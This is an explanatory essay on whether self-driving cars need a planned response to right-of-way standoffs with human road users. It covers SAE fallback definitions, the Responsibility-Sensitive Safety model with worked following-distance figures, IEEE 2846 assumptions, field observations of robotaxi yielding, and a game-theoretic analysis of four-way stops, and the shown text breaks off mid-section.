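# Do self-driving cars need a fallback plan for human road users?

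## How drivers settle who goes first, and what "fallback" means

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose automated system does all the driving within set conditions, without a human driver monitoring it. Companies already run such cars as taxis; Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, single out Waymo's services in the western United States and Baidu's Apollo in China. The cars share streets with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who settle many times a day which of them goes first. In some cases, traffic law gives one road user the right of way, meaning priority over another where their paths conflict. People settle the rest themselves by slowing down, edging forward, waving and occasionally breaking a rule.

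Engineers have a standard procedure, called fallback, for when a car's equipment fails. It is much less clear whether that procedure also applies when the equipment works but the car and a human across the junction cannot settle who goes first.

### A four-way stop

At a junction with a stop sign on every approach, the usual rule in the United States is that cars leave in the order they arrived. A self-driving car might arrive first and stop, and a human driver might then arrive on the cross street, slow down, and roll forward out of turn.

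A human driver in the first car would barely notice the encounter. She would see the other car edge forward, keep her foot on the brake until it cleared the junction, and then go. If she were in a hurry, she might pull away at once, and the other driver would probably stop. Either order works as long as both drivers choose the same one.

Drivers usually manage to settle who goes first because speeds are low, so a wrong guess means only a light touch of the brake, and because each driver can read the other's movement. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on meetings at unmarked junctions, relies on the idea that a driver who slows is letting the other in, while one who keeps pace is claiming priority. The paper treats this as an everyday observation, and most drivers will recognise it.

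Each driver would rather go first, but would rather go second than have both cars sit there, let alone collide. Game theorists call this kind of situation the battle of the sexes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the psychologists Thibaut and Kelley's 1959 argument that people who repeatedly face such a game do better to agree beforehand on a rule, such as taking turns, than to bargain each time with threats and promises. First come, first served is one such rule. Once the human at the four-way stop ignores it, the two parties have to bargain again, with only a few seconds to do so and only the movement of their cars to communicate.

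Even two human drivers sometimes fail to settle who goes first, and both start, brake and wait. Usually one then waves the other on or loses patience and goes. A self-driving car cannot wave the other driver through. Suppose it begins to pull out, detects the human's car rolling forward and brakes. The human sees it move, realises it was there first and brakes too. If the self-driving car then waits for the human to clear the junction, while the human waits for it to use its priority, the result is a standoff in which neither moves.

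### What people do for each other

The first driver at the four-way stop could be waiting patiently for any of several reasons, and the reason matters for a self-driving car that has to imitate this behavior.

A driver who lets another go first may be waiving her own priority. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021), a study of the rules of the road, gives the familiar case of a driver with the right of way who lets another car join the flow of traffic. Nobody is entitled to be let in this way, and no law forbids it.

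She may instead be making allowance for a mistake, which means adjusting her own driving so that someone else's error or need does no harm. A driver on a motorway does this when the car in the next lane starts to drift across because its driver hasn't looked, and she notices early enough to ease off and leave it room. She gives up little by choice in doing so.

Drivers also bend rules to keep traffic moving. The best-known American example is the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom at traffic lights. When the light turns green, the first driver waiting to turn left goes at once, crossing the path of oncoming cars that legally have priority, and the first oncoming driver briefly holds back. This helps on a narrow street with no turning lane, where one car waiting to turn left can hold up everyone behind it. Only the turning driver breaks the rule, and often sets off before knowing whether the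 oncoming driver will give up priority. Tennant and colleagues mention a clearer example of rule-bending in Britain, where drivers sometimes have to make judgements that might break a rule to let an emergency vehicle through, although the Highway Code advises them to avoid mounting the kerb.

Some of these acts are harder to design into a self-driving car than others. A car can waive its priority without breaking any law, though it may end up in a standoff if the human doesn't notice or declines the offer. Making allowance for people's mistakes requires the car to predict them well. Bending a rule requires a company to decide in advance to let its cars break the law, which raises the separate question of what legal standard the cars must meet.

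### Four layers of rules and two kinds of expectation

Tennant and colleagues sort the rules that govern behaviour on the road into four layers. The laws of physics determine what a driver can and cannot do, legal rules what a driver must and must not do, advisory guidance what a driver should do, and social norms what drivers tend to do. A norm is also a shared and mostly unwritten expectation about how road users behave and ought to behave. All four layers apply at the four-way stop. A car at walking pace can physically stop within a couple of metres, and the second driver is legally required to wait. Ordinary driving advice is that the first driver should not insist on her priority, and the social norm is that she lets the other car go and perhaps shakes her head.

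Formal traffic rules and informal customs overlap in the UK's Highway Code. A driver who breaks a rule that says "must" commits a criminal offence. Rules that say "should" are advice, though a court may count a breach against the driver in a later dispute. The code has included some informal customs since its first edition in 1931, when the transport minister called it "a code of good manners" in the foreword.

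Where the layers conflict, Tennant and colleagues observe, people use common sense or the police and the courts settle the matter, much of it after the event. A computer scientist at a self-driving car company objected, telling them, "you cannot work like this in a robotic car. Tell me in advance!" He has a point, but human drivers at a junction don't get a ruling in advance either, so they act on what they expect of one another.

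The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two kinds of such expectations. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people will do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a normative expectation differs from a person's own opinion about what is right, and beliefs about other people's opinions often affect behaviour more than that personal opinion does. In Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they hold both kinds of expectation about it.

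That conditional character separates social norms from moral ones. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, points out that "nobody else does it" is a reasonable excuse for ignoring a social norm but not for doing someone serious harm. Social norms also differ from laws, which the state sets out explicitly and backs with formal penalties. A social norm is vaguer, has no identifiable starting date and relies on informal sanctions such as praise, ridicule or, most often on the road, honking.

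*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work at Waymo, applies the distinction to driving. Its clearest example of a difference between the two expectations is speeding. People expect other drivers to speed, but they also think drivers ought to keep to a safe speed, anchored by the posted limit. For infant car seats, the two expectations now nearly match: in a 2021 study, 98.8% of children under one were in a seat. The paper's short definition of a normative expectation leaves out other people's opinions, but the paper includes them when it adds that such expectations are reciprocal. A driver expects others to conform and believes that they expect the same of her.

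The human driver who rolls forward at the four-way stop violates a normative expectation, about what drivers should do, but hardly an empirical one, about what they actually do, since everybody has seen it done. A self-driving car therefore needs both kinds of expectation. Copying what drivers actually do would teach it rolling stops and speeding along with courtesy, but it would be unprepared for the driver who rolls forward if it relied only on what people agree should happen.

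If people follow social norms conditionally, they may not fully extend them to a car with nobody in the driving seat. Someone who lets a stranger merge can tell herself that another stranger will let her in tomorrow. The theory doesn't settle whether people see self-driving cars as part of that arrangement, so the question has to be tested empirically.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues also rank what people expect of driving, putting safety above courtesy. In their scheme, discourteous driving can still count as good if it is safe, but unsafe driving cannot, however courteous it is. This ranking is sensible, but it also supports the view that a self-driving car needs only caution. A car that freezes at a junction and annoys everyone could still count as driving well, if freezing there really endangers nobody.

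### The technical meaning of fallback

Engineers take the word "fallback" from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, from the engineering society SAE International. It grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a system that can drive everywhere a person could). Today's robotaxis are at Level 4, which means the automated system does all the driving and handles its own failures within the places, weather, times of day and kinds of traffic it was designed for. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain.

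At Level 4, fallback is the automated system's response to a system failure or to leaving its operational design domain. SAE International defines a system failure as a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. In either case, the system has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In SAE International's example, a driverless vehicle in a mapped city centre suffers a failure, switches on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

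The definition covers a car that parks on the shoulder, but it also covers one that stops in its lane. A critique published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that this is too loose. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, then every system always reaches it, and a car that can only stop in its lane qualifies for Level 4. The critique proposes replacing the term with two others. The attainable condition is the best that the car can do with all its limitations, including those of its automated system. The expected condition is what a properly working system should achieve in that vehicle and those surroundings, which means stopping outside the active travel lane unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it.

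Two of its examples show the difference. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver of any kind could reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the best attainable outcome and the expected one. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is then still the best attainable outcome, but it falls short of the expected one, and the automated system has failed.

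A car stuck at a four-way stop is in an active lane, although nothing is broken. This does not meet the stricter standard unless the person opposite counts as part of the surroundings.

### Why a standoff is different

In the standoff, the self-driving car's sensors are tracking the other car correctly, and its brakes and computers work. The junction is on its map and the weather is fine. Neither of SAE International's two events has happened, so nothing triggers the fallback.

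Under J3016, the car is still doing ordinary driving. SAE International lists some ways of dealing with other people, including "sounding the horn, signaling, gesturing", among the subtasks of driving. The British standards body BSI publishes a similar vocabulary. Its list of reasons why a vehicle may need fallback includes mechanical breakdown, failure of the automated system, departure from the design domain and an unresponsive human driver, but not a disagreement with another road user.

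A design domain may specify traffic characteristics, so a manufacturer could try to bring standoffs under the definition of "fallback" by declaring that its cars work only where other people take their turn. This seems unpromising, because hardly any city street would qualify and the car would detect that it had left its domain only when the other driver was already moving.

Kröger and Brettin offer a better case for including standoffs. They list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (the driving that leads up to the stop), including "violations of traffic rules by others". They class these violations as changes in environmental conditions, along with fog banks, flash ice and landslides. They also report that regulations require the manoeuvre when the automated system is "stuck", as well as when it fails or reaches the limits of its domain.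 If so, at least some regulations cover a case that J3016 leaves out, and a long enough standoff could trigger a technical fallback.

But the fallback is meant to bring the car safely to a stop, and the car at the four-way stop has already stopped. It could pull over if there is room. Otherwise, the fallback would leave it where it is with its hazard lights on.

Restarting could be a bigger problem. According to Kröger and Brettin, the EU's rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after the system's self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. An international standard from 2024, ISO 23793-1, calls for human interaction every time. Beyond this, they found no detailed specification of how a car should return to traffic. Such caution makes sense after a hardware fault, but the cause of a standoff may disappear within two seconds, when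 the human drives off. A car that had formally entered a minimal risk condition could then be left waiting for clearance at an empty junction.

Stopping can also harm other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects publicly reported incidents, including one from 2026 in Austin, Texas, in which a self-driving car reportedly halted in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. Older entries include complaints by San Francisco's transport agency in 2023 about robotaxis that made unplanned stops in travel lanes and blocked buses and streetcars. These incidents are good evidence that a stationary car can do harm without hitting anything, but weaker evidence about negotiation, because the entries cover bad weather, missing headlights, emergency scenes and a delivery robot, and none describes a simple dispute over who goes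 first. The paper also treats the minimal risk condition as a response to uncertainty in general, which is broader than SAE International's definition and makes ordinary hesitation look like fallback.

Standards bodies are working on related problems. In December 2025 the industry consortium AVSC (2025) issued a taxonomy of stopped conditions for driverless vehicles. Tandon and colleagues describe a draft standard, IEEE P3474, for measuring whether an automated system behaves as people expect, including where the right of way is ambiguous. That standard would test how well a car handles ordinary encounters, but a car that did well on it could still occasionally get stuck.

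The question concerns cases where every component works and the car is inside its design domain, but ordinary driving has not settled whether the car or a human goes first. Is it enough for the car to keep driving as it ordinarily would, with the technical fallback in reserve, or does it need a separate social fallback, a planned response for these cases?

Those who think the existing arrangement is enough can argue that a car that cannot get through a four-way stop is just driving badly and should drive better. Others can reply that agreement takes two parties, and the other party may be confused, distracted or stubborn, which leaves even skilled human drivers stuck. Both points are correct as far as they go. The two sides disagree about how many encounters remain unsettled once the car drives well, and how much harm it does by standing still in those cases.

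There are four main proposals. The car could drive cautiously and give way when in doubt, on the grounds that a car that yields seldom hits anyone. It could negotiate as human drivers do, for instance through virtual bargaining, in which each side works out what both would agree to if they could talk. It could ask for remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises it or confirms a move but doesn't steer it. Or the authorities could change roads, signals or enforcement so that fewer encounters need negotiating.

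## Drive cautiously and give way when in doubt

A self-driving car could leave plenty of room, never insist on its priority and stop whenever it is unsure. Supporters of this approach can argue that such a car needs no social fallback, because it allows for human mistakes without having to understand them.

A driver at a four-way stop rolls forward out of turn. She may be distracted or rude, or she may believe she arrived first. A cautious self-driving car can give way without knowing the reason. It measures her position and speed, works out where she could be in the next few seconds, and stays out of that space until she has gone.

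Any system that tries to read people's intentions will sometimes get them wrong, and some mistakes are far more dangerous than others. If a self-driving car thinks a slowing driver is letting it in when she is only looking for a house number, it may pull out in front of her, whereas waiting for a driver who really is letting it in wastes only a few seconds. Most standoffs would also be short, since people get impatient and go. If self-driving cars always gave way, human drivers would soon learn to go first, and "the human goes first" is as workable a rule as first come, first served. The rule fails when the other party is just as cautious, and pedestrians may learn to exploit it, but a supporter could treat both as exceptions.

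Driving cautiously depends on how much room counts as enough. Engineers define this with a safety envelope, the distances a car must keep so that it can avoid a crash under stated assumptions about other road users. According to Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, safety envelope models come with a mathematical argument that no crashes would happen if every driver adopted the model. A well-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from 2017. Researchers still build on it, most recently in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

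### The five rules of RSS

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while working at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They accept that a car cannot avoid every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, cannot stop a neighbour from swerving into it, and could rule out that risk only by staying off the road. They aim for a car that never causes a crash and that makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes.

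The word "reasonable" comes from the duty of care in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. That duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The paper aims for a precise version of it that agrees with how people understand it, lets the car drive briskly, and is simple enough for engineers to prove that the car obeys it. The paper favors proof over road testing because testing would take an unmanageable number of miles. According to the paper, a human driver has about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash in each hour of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take roughly 30 billion miles, and the company would have to start again after every software change.

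"Do not hit someone from behind" is the rule with the simplest mathematics. The car must keep far enough back to stop even if the car in front brakes suddenly. If the distance falls below that minimum, the car must, after a short response time, brake at no less than a set rate until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is that two cars must come too close before they can collide, and the required braking always restores a safe distance or stops the rear car before they touch. The same reasoning applies each time they come too close.

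The rule "Do not cut in recklessly" applies the idea to sideways movement. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and what each must do depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a driver moves into a lane too close in front of another car, the sideways distance became unsafe last, so she has to stop moving sideways.

"Right-of-way is given, not taken" matters most at the four-way stop. A car with priority may expect others to give way, but it may not drive into someone who doesn't. Suppose a light turns green while another car is still stuck in the junction. The car with the green light must brake if it has enough distance. The paper treats pedestrians the same way. A car approaching a green light may assume that a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will stay there, and it need not slow down for her. It must stop if she steps out while it still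 can, but under the paper's rules it is not responsible if she steps out too late for that.

"Be careful of areas with limited visibility" means that the car must assume that somebody could be hidden behind a building or a parked bus and moving at any reasonable speed. It may ignore unreasonable speeds, because otherwise it could never pull out past a building. A hidden vehicle far down the road might always be travelling fast enough to hit it.

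The remaining rule is "If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, you must do it." With this rule, RSS allows for other people's mistakes. If another driver does not respond as she should, the car must brake or steer out of her way if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the driving model of the same name, points out that the model's safety proofs assume that other vehicles act responsibly. The proofs show that nobody would collide if all road users followed the model's rules. If others break them, the car can still be in a crash, and the model guarantees only that the car did not cause it.

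RSS also allows more assertive driving than a policy of giving way when in doubt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to "overly-defensive driving", which they expect to confuse human drivers and block traffic. Their example is a car that changes lanes only when the gap is so large that nobody else has to adjust. They would even let a car without priority enter from a side road as long as the car on the main road can stop in time. Their follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2018), proposes a version for all modern cars that would keep a car out of dangerous situations without slowing it down everywhere. Someone who wants a self-driving car to give way whenever it is unsure can use the distances from RSS, but has to add a rule for giving way.

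### Working out the following distance

The minimum distance behind another car is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might still be speeding up, at a rate of at most a. Afterwards it brakes at a rate of b_min or more. The front car brakes at a rate of b_max at most.

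The formula compares two stopping distances. The terms v_r·ρ and ½·a·ρ² together give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, in the worst case where it accelerates the whole time. By then it is travelling at v_r + ρ·a, and the next term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. The front car travels forward while it brakes, so the formula subtracts that distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 m before braking and 32 m while braking, or 39.75 m in all. The front car stops in about 14.1 m, so the rear car has to stay about 25.7 m behind it.

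Now suppose that the front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s². It needs 18.75 m to stop, and the required distance falls to 21.0 m. The road and the self-driving car are exactly as before. The car follows nearly five metres closer only because its designers expect gentler braking from the driver in front. Other assumptions change the result even more:

| Assumption | Required distance at 15 m/s |
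|---|---|
| Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² (the example above) | 25.7 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| Front car could stop dead | 39.8 m |
| As in the example, but the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| As in the example, but the rear car takes 2 seconds to respond | 65.1 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value of b_max covers nearly everything the driver in front might do but makes the car extremely defensive. With an infinite value, the car would treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. They therefore want regulators to set the values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its RSS software, describes its values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

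### What people do with the gap

A human driver who follows one second behind another car at 15 m/s leaves a gap of 15 m. If she takes a full second to react when the car in front brakes, she travels those 15 m before she starts braking, and she avoids a crash only if she brakes at least as hard as that car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers commonly leave a gap of much less than a second and a half.

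Driving instructors recommend a longer gap. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page compares the formula with the "two-second rule" for new drivers, which gives 30 m at this speed. The 25.7 m in the example is slightly less than people think a driver should leave, and much more than many drivers do leave. Few people would criticise a self-driving car for keeping that distance, but some drivers would pull into the gap.

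If a car 4.5 m long moves into the middle of the gap, it leaves about 10.6 m in front of the self-driving car. According to Mobileye, a car running RSS brakes as soon as the distance is too short and continues until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. At 4 m/s², this would take a little under a second and slow the self-driving car from 54 to about 42 km/h, if the other car keeps its speed. By the time the self-driving car is back at 54 km/h with its full gap, it has dropped back about 15 m, which delays it by one second.

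Twenty cut-ins would delay a cautious car by about twenty seconds, so the common complaint that it would never get anywhere because people would keep cutting in seems exaggerated. The braking is a bigger concern, because somebody may be following closely. The crash records of cautious cars can be used to estimate how much harm it does.

*Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025), a report on experiments in live traffic, describes human drivers who temporarily accept a short gap after someone moves in front of them, so they don't have to react abruptly. When another driver cuts in, the original RSS paper requires a manoeuvre that restores the safe distance within a planning period, so designers could also choose gentler braking.

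A self-driving car can be timid in easy encounters and still dangerous in difficult ones. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, mostly in simulation. In 81% of the test cases, it over-reacted to a car cutting in, and in 71% of the crosswalk cases it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had already crossed. Yet it failed eight of fourteen basic driving skills, and it collided in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. The testers deliberately included many risky cases, and they caution that the system may not match commercial ones such as Waymo's, so the figures are weak evidence about today's robotaxis.

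Changing lanes is harder for a cautious car than following. To avoid cutting in recklessly, it has to apply the formula to the human driver it would be pulling in front of. Intel puts a human's response time at about two seconds, so if the other numbers stay the same, that driver needs 65 m behind the self-driving car. With the self-driving car's own length and the 25.7 m it needs in front, the gap has to be about 95 m.

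A car that waited for a 95 m gap in city traffic could wait a long time, and human drivers accept much smaller gaps. In the live-traffic experiments, human drivers and the assistance systems in their cars both changed lanes with less room than the critical distance in UN Regulation 171, and both forced drivers behind them to slow down. The designers could shorten the gap by assuming that the driver behind will react faster or brake harder, but the car would then be relying on that driver to make room, which the cautious approach was meant to avoid.

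### How IEEE 2846 handles the assumptions

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out which assumptions developers must make about other road users. It covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. In slides introducing the standard, IEEE (2022) asks whether a driver following another car plans for the hardest braking theoretically possible or for what she expects from experience.

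The standard covers common situations such as following another vehicle, driving alongside one, approaching a pedestrian who is crossing, and entering a junction with or without a clear view. For each, it lists the features of other people's movement that need a limit. When one car follows another, the limit is the hardest braking to expect from the car in front (b_max in the RSS formula). At a junction, developers must also consider how gently others might brake, how quickly they might change direction and how long they might take to respond. The standard leaves the numbers to developers, and a companion document, IEEE 3321, offers guidance on choosing and checking them.

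The junction scenario includes road users who violate the right of way or give up their own. The human who rolls forward at the four-way stop is therefore foreseeable, and a developer who follows the standard must account for her. But the standard's limits concern how she could move, and don't help the car work out whether she intends to go or wait.

Choosing the numbers can be difficult. The slides list published measurements of pedestrian speed from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction, which is about as fast as a world-class sprinter. A car that always allowed for the maximum would have to drive very slowly through town, but one that assumed the average would underestimate anyone who hurries. Regulators had given little help by January 2022, when IEEE's working group could find only two such assumptions in regulation. A German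 rule let developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives 28.5 m in the example above. A UN rule for automated lane keeping classed any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

The current edition is still IEEE 2846-2022, published in April 2022. An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and road users. IEEE (2026) reported in May that the approved draft was on sale and the formal version would follow in the summer.

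IEEE's working group says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system and does not cover errors in perception or prediction. Even if a developer makes sensible assumptions about pedestrians, the car could still hit someone its sensors missed.

### Why a car that avoids blame can still get stuck

The main objection to relying on safety envelopes is that they deal with collisions and blame but don't ensure that the car makes progress. A car that never leaves its parking space complies with all five RSS rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their cars to make progress, but they treated this as a goal for the whole design rather than a rule. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), which studies the rules with formal logic, draws a sixth from their remarks. Under this rule, a car trying to change lanes should not wait forever for a perfect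 gap, though it could still wait ten minutes.

At the four-way stop, RSS lets the self-driving car go first if the human is moving slowly enough to stop. It also lets the human go first if the self-driving car can stop, and it lets both wait. More generally, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says that RSS obliges a car to avoid aggressive driving and permits it to drive assertively. When both parties are allowed to go but neither has to, they can end up in a standoff.

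*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) makes the related criticism that RSS doesn't explain what right of way is or when one road user should transfer it to another. It suggests that when no rule or danger decides the matter, human drivers mostly leave the space to whoever can occupy it faster and more easily. A self-driving car would have to judge who that is from the other driver's movement.

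Edwin Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, raised this objection early, in the Axios article *"Do no harm" is a poor standard for self-driving cars*. He describes a pedestrian who has the right of way at a crosswalk but is waiting for the car to pass. A good driver understands this and goes, but a car that only avoids blame stops and waits for her. Olson also thinks a good driver doesn't brake sharply for a light that has just turned red when a fast car is close behind.

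RSS has some trouble with that last example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a car to speed up a little whenever someone approached fast from behind, but they left this out of the basic rules because the car might then have to both accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the one in front. Their rules let the car check its duties towards each neighbour separately, which keeps the proof and the computation manageable. As a result, the basic rules require a driver to do little for the person following her.

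The other part of the objection is that choosing the assumptions is a judgement about norms. *Algorithmic Ethics* calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social", since it depends on what a particular society accepts. The value of b_max determines how hard a driver may brake before she shares the blame for being hit. RSS also allows a car passing parked vehicles to assume that no hidden pedestrian will suddenly run out, which many drivers would not assume outside a primary school. Designers can set stricter values for such places, but they need to know where people would expect them.

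So the car's designers have to understand people, even if the car doesn't. Much of that work currently falls to the industry. The IEEE group responsible for the standard had eight voting members in May 2026, all of them companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber. Regulators attended occasionally as observers.

Defenders of the cautious approach can reply that all drivers make assumptions about others, and that this approach at least makes them explicit and adjustable. If 8 m/s² turns out to be too low for b_max, a regulator can raise it to 10, and anyone can calculate that cars will then follow 2.8 m further back at 54 km/h. After a crash, investigators can check which assumption failed. A system that learned to drive by imitating people also relies on assumptions, but they are much harder to find.

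This is a good answer to the worry about norms, at least if regulators choose the parameter values. It is less convincing about progress, because no value of b_max or ρ determines when a stationary car should move. The designers could set a time limit after which the car edges forward and checks whether the other driver holds back, but the car would then be negotiating with that driver.

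## Negotiate as human drivers do

A self-driving car can negotiate by edging forward after a few seconds and letting the other driver respond by staying put or driving off. Supporters of negotiation want cars to handle most encounters this way from the start, because people respond to a car's movements whether or not its designers planned for that. Tandon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the incidents they collected, and call for "human-interactive autonomy" in place of passive fallback.

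### Driving as joint action

*Negotiating the traffic* (Chater, Misyak and colleagues, 2019) describes driving as joint action, in which drivers adjust to each other without anyone coordinating them. Its main example is a car that has to cross into the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction while another car approaches. One of them has to hold back, and the usual rule gives priority to the car staying in its own lane. But if the approaching car is slow and not speeding up, the other car may have time to go first.

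Signals don't always help. Suppose the approaching driver switches on her left indicator (this is in Britain, so she drives on the left). If the turning is level with the obstruction, she is about to use the space the first car needs, so that car should wait. If there is a driveway just before the obstruction, she may be about to turn into it and leave the space free. Flashing headlights can mean "after you" or "I'm coming", depending on her speed and local habit.

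Chater and colleagues conclude that writing a complete list of rules for such encounters would be difficult, perhaps impossible, because small changes in the layout reverse what a signal means. They also doubt that a car could drive by simple rules and hand the difficult encounters to a human, because recognising that an encounter is difficult may take the same skill as handling it. Similarly, a chess player may discover that a position is hard only by trying to find a move.

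The computer scientist Barry Brown reaches the same view from watching traffic. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), he writes that drivers combine small elements of movement to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the researchers Erik Vinkhuyzen and Melissa Cefkin, who studied traffic for Nissan, have made similar arguments.

A policy of giving way when in doubt has a serious problem, because people also interpret a stop. Hannah Pelikan, who films encounters with self-driving shuttle buses, says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that human interaction has no "time-out mode". When a bus stops because its software is unsure, it looks to the driver behind as if it has detected something, and to a pedestrian as if it is letting her cross. Pelikan adds that when people make room for a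 vehicle, it should move quickly. If it waits until it is certain, they may no longer be making room.

### What "The Halting Problem" observed

Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023), in *The Halting problem*, studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while riding in self-driving cars. They examined short sequences in detail and found that the cars had particular trouble with yielding. The cars could not reliably tell when to stop for someone, or when someone was stopping for them.

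The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one of these encounters. A family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car slowed as it approached, and the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car started moving, and they jumped back onto the pavement. The passenger rolled down the window and shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

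Nobody in this encounter was pushy. The family offered to wait, and the car did not respond. After 11 seconds, they reasonably took the stationary car as an offer to let them cross. A more cautious car would also have stopped, and might have waited longer, but the family would still have had to guess when it would leave.

The study shows what can go wrong in cars from 2023 or earlier, but not how often, because enthusiasts choose what to film and upload, and awkward encounters make better videos than smooth ones. Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States himself. In February 2026 he told Stockholm University that they still struggle at four-way stops, where they wait a long time before deciding, sometimes set off at the same moment as another car, and then stop again. He gave no figures, and some cars have changed a good deal since 2025, so it is unclear how well his description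 fits the newest software.

### The four-way stop as a game

A self-driving car and a human-driven car arrive at a four-way stop at the same time. Each can go or wait. Suppose that if one goes and the other waits, the first loses no time and the second loses 3 seconds. If both wait, each loses 6 seconds. If both go, they crash, which we treat as being as bad as losing 1,000 seconds. That figure is far too low for a serious crash but adequate for a bump at walking pace.

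| | Human goes | Human waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | 1,000 each | car 0, human 3 |
| **Car waits** | car 3, human 0 | 6 each |

Two outcomes are stable, in the sense that neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In one, the car goes and the human waits. The car has nothing to gain by waiting, and the human would turn a loss of 3 into a loss of 1,000 by going. In the other, they swap places. (Game theorists call such outcomes Nash equilibria.)

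A standoff is not stable in this sense, because either side could save 6 seconds by going if the other kept waiting. Standoffs happen because neither side is sure the other will wait.

The game has one more equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random. Let p be the probability that the human goes. If the car goes, its expected loss is 1,000p. If it waits, it loses 3 seconds when the human goes and 6 when she doesn't, which comes to 3p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 3p. The car has no reason to prefer either choice when the two are equal:

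1,000p = 6 − 3p, so p = 6/1,003 ≈ 0.6%

The game is symmetrical, so the car also goes with probability 0.6%. Both wait in about 98.8% of encounters (0.994 × 0.994). One goes and the other yields in about 1.2%, and they crash about once in 28,000 encounters.

Each side loses just under 6 seconds on average, twice what it would lose if it always yielded and the other always went. If they agreed to take turns, each would lose 1.5 seconds on average. Two careful drivers with no way to decide who goes first would therefore spend nearly all their encounters waiting for each other.

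Human drivers don't behave like this, partly because conventions such as "first come, first served" or, in a tie, "the car on the right goes" select one of the stable outcomes. Once each side expects the other to follow a convention, neither gains by breaking it. But both have to apply it in the same way. If a self-driving car's sensors show that it arrived 0.3 seconds before a human driver on its right, and she thinks they tied, both may expect to go first.

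The game also leaves out braking. At walking pace, two drivers who both set off usually notice and stop. Suppose each then loses 8 seconds rather than 1,000. The same calculation gives p = 6/(8 + 3), or about 55%. Both drivers now wait in only 21% of encounters, but both start in 30%. In the remaining half, one goes and the other yields. This is much closer to what Brown describes, with cars starting together and stopping again. It also explains why drivers inch forward, since a small movement shows an intention to go and is easy to reverse.

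### Virtual bargaining

Conventions cover the common cases. For the rest, Chater and colleagues propose virtual bargaining, in which each side acts on the agreement the two would reach if they could talk.

At the four-way stop, a self-driving car could do this in four steps:

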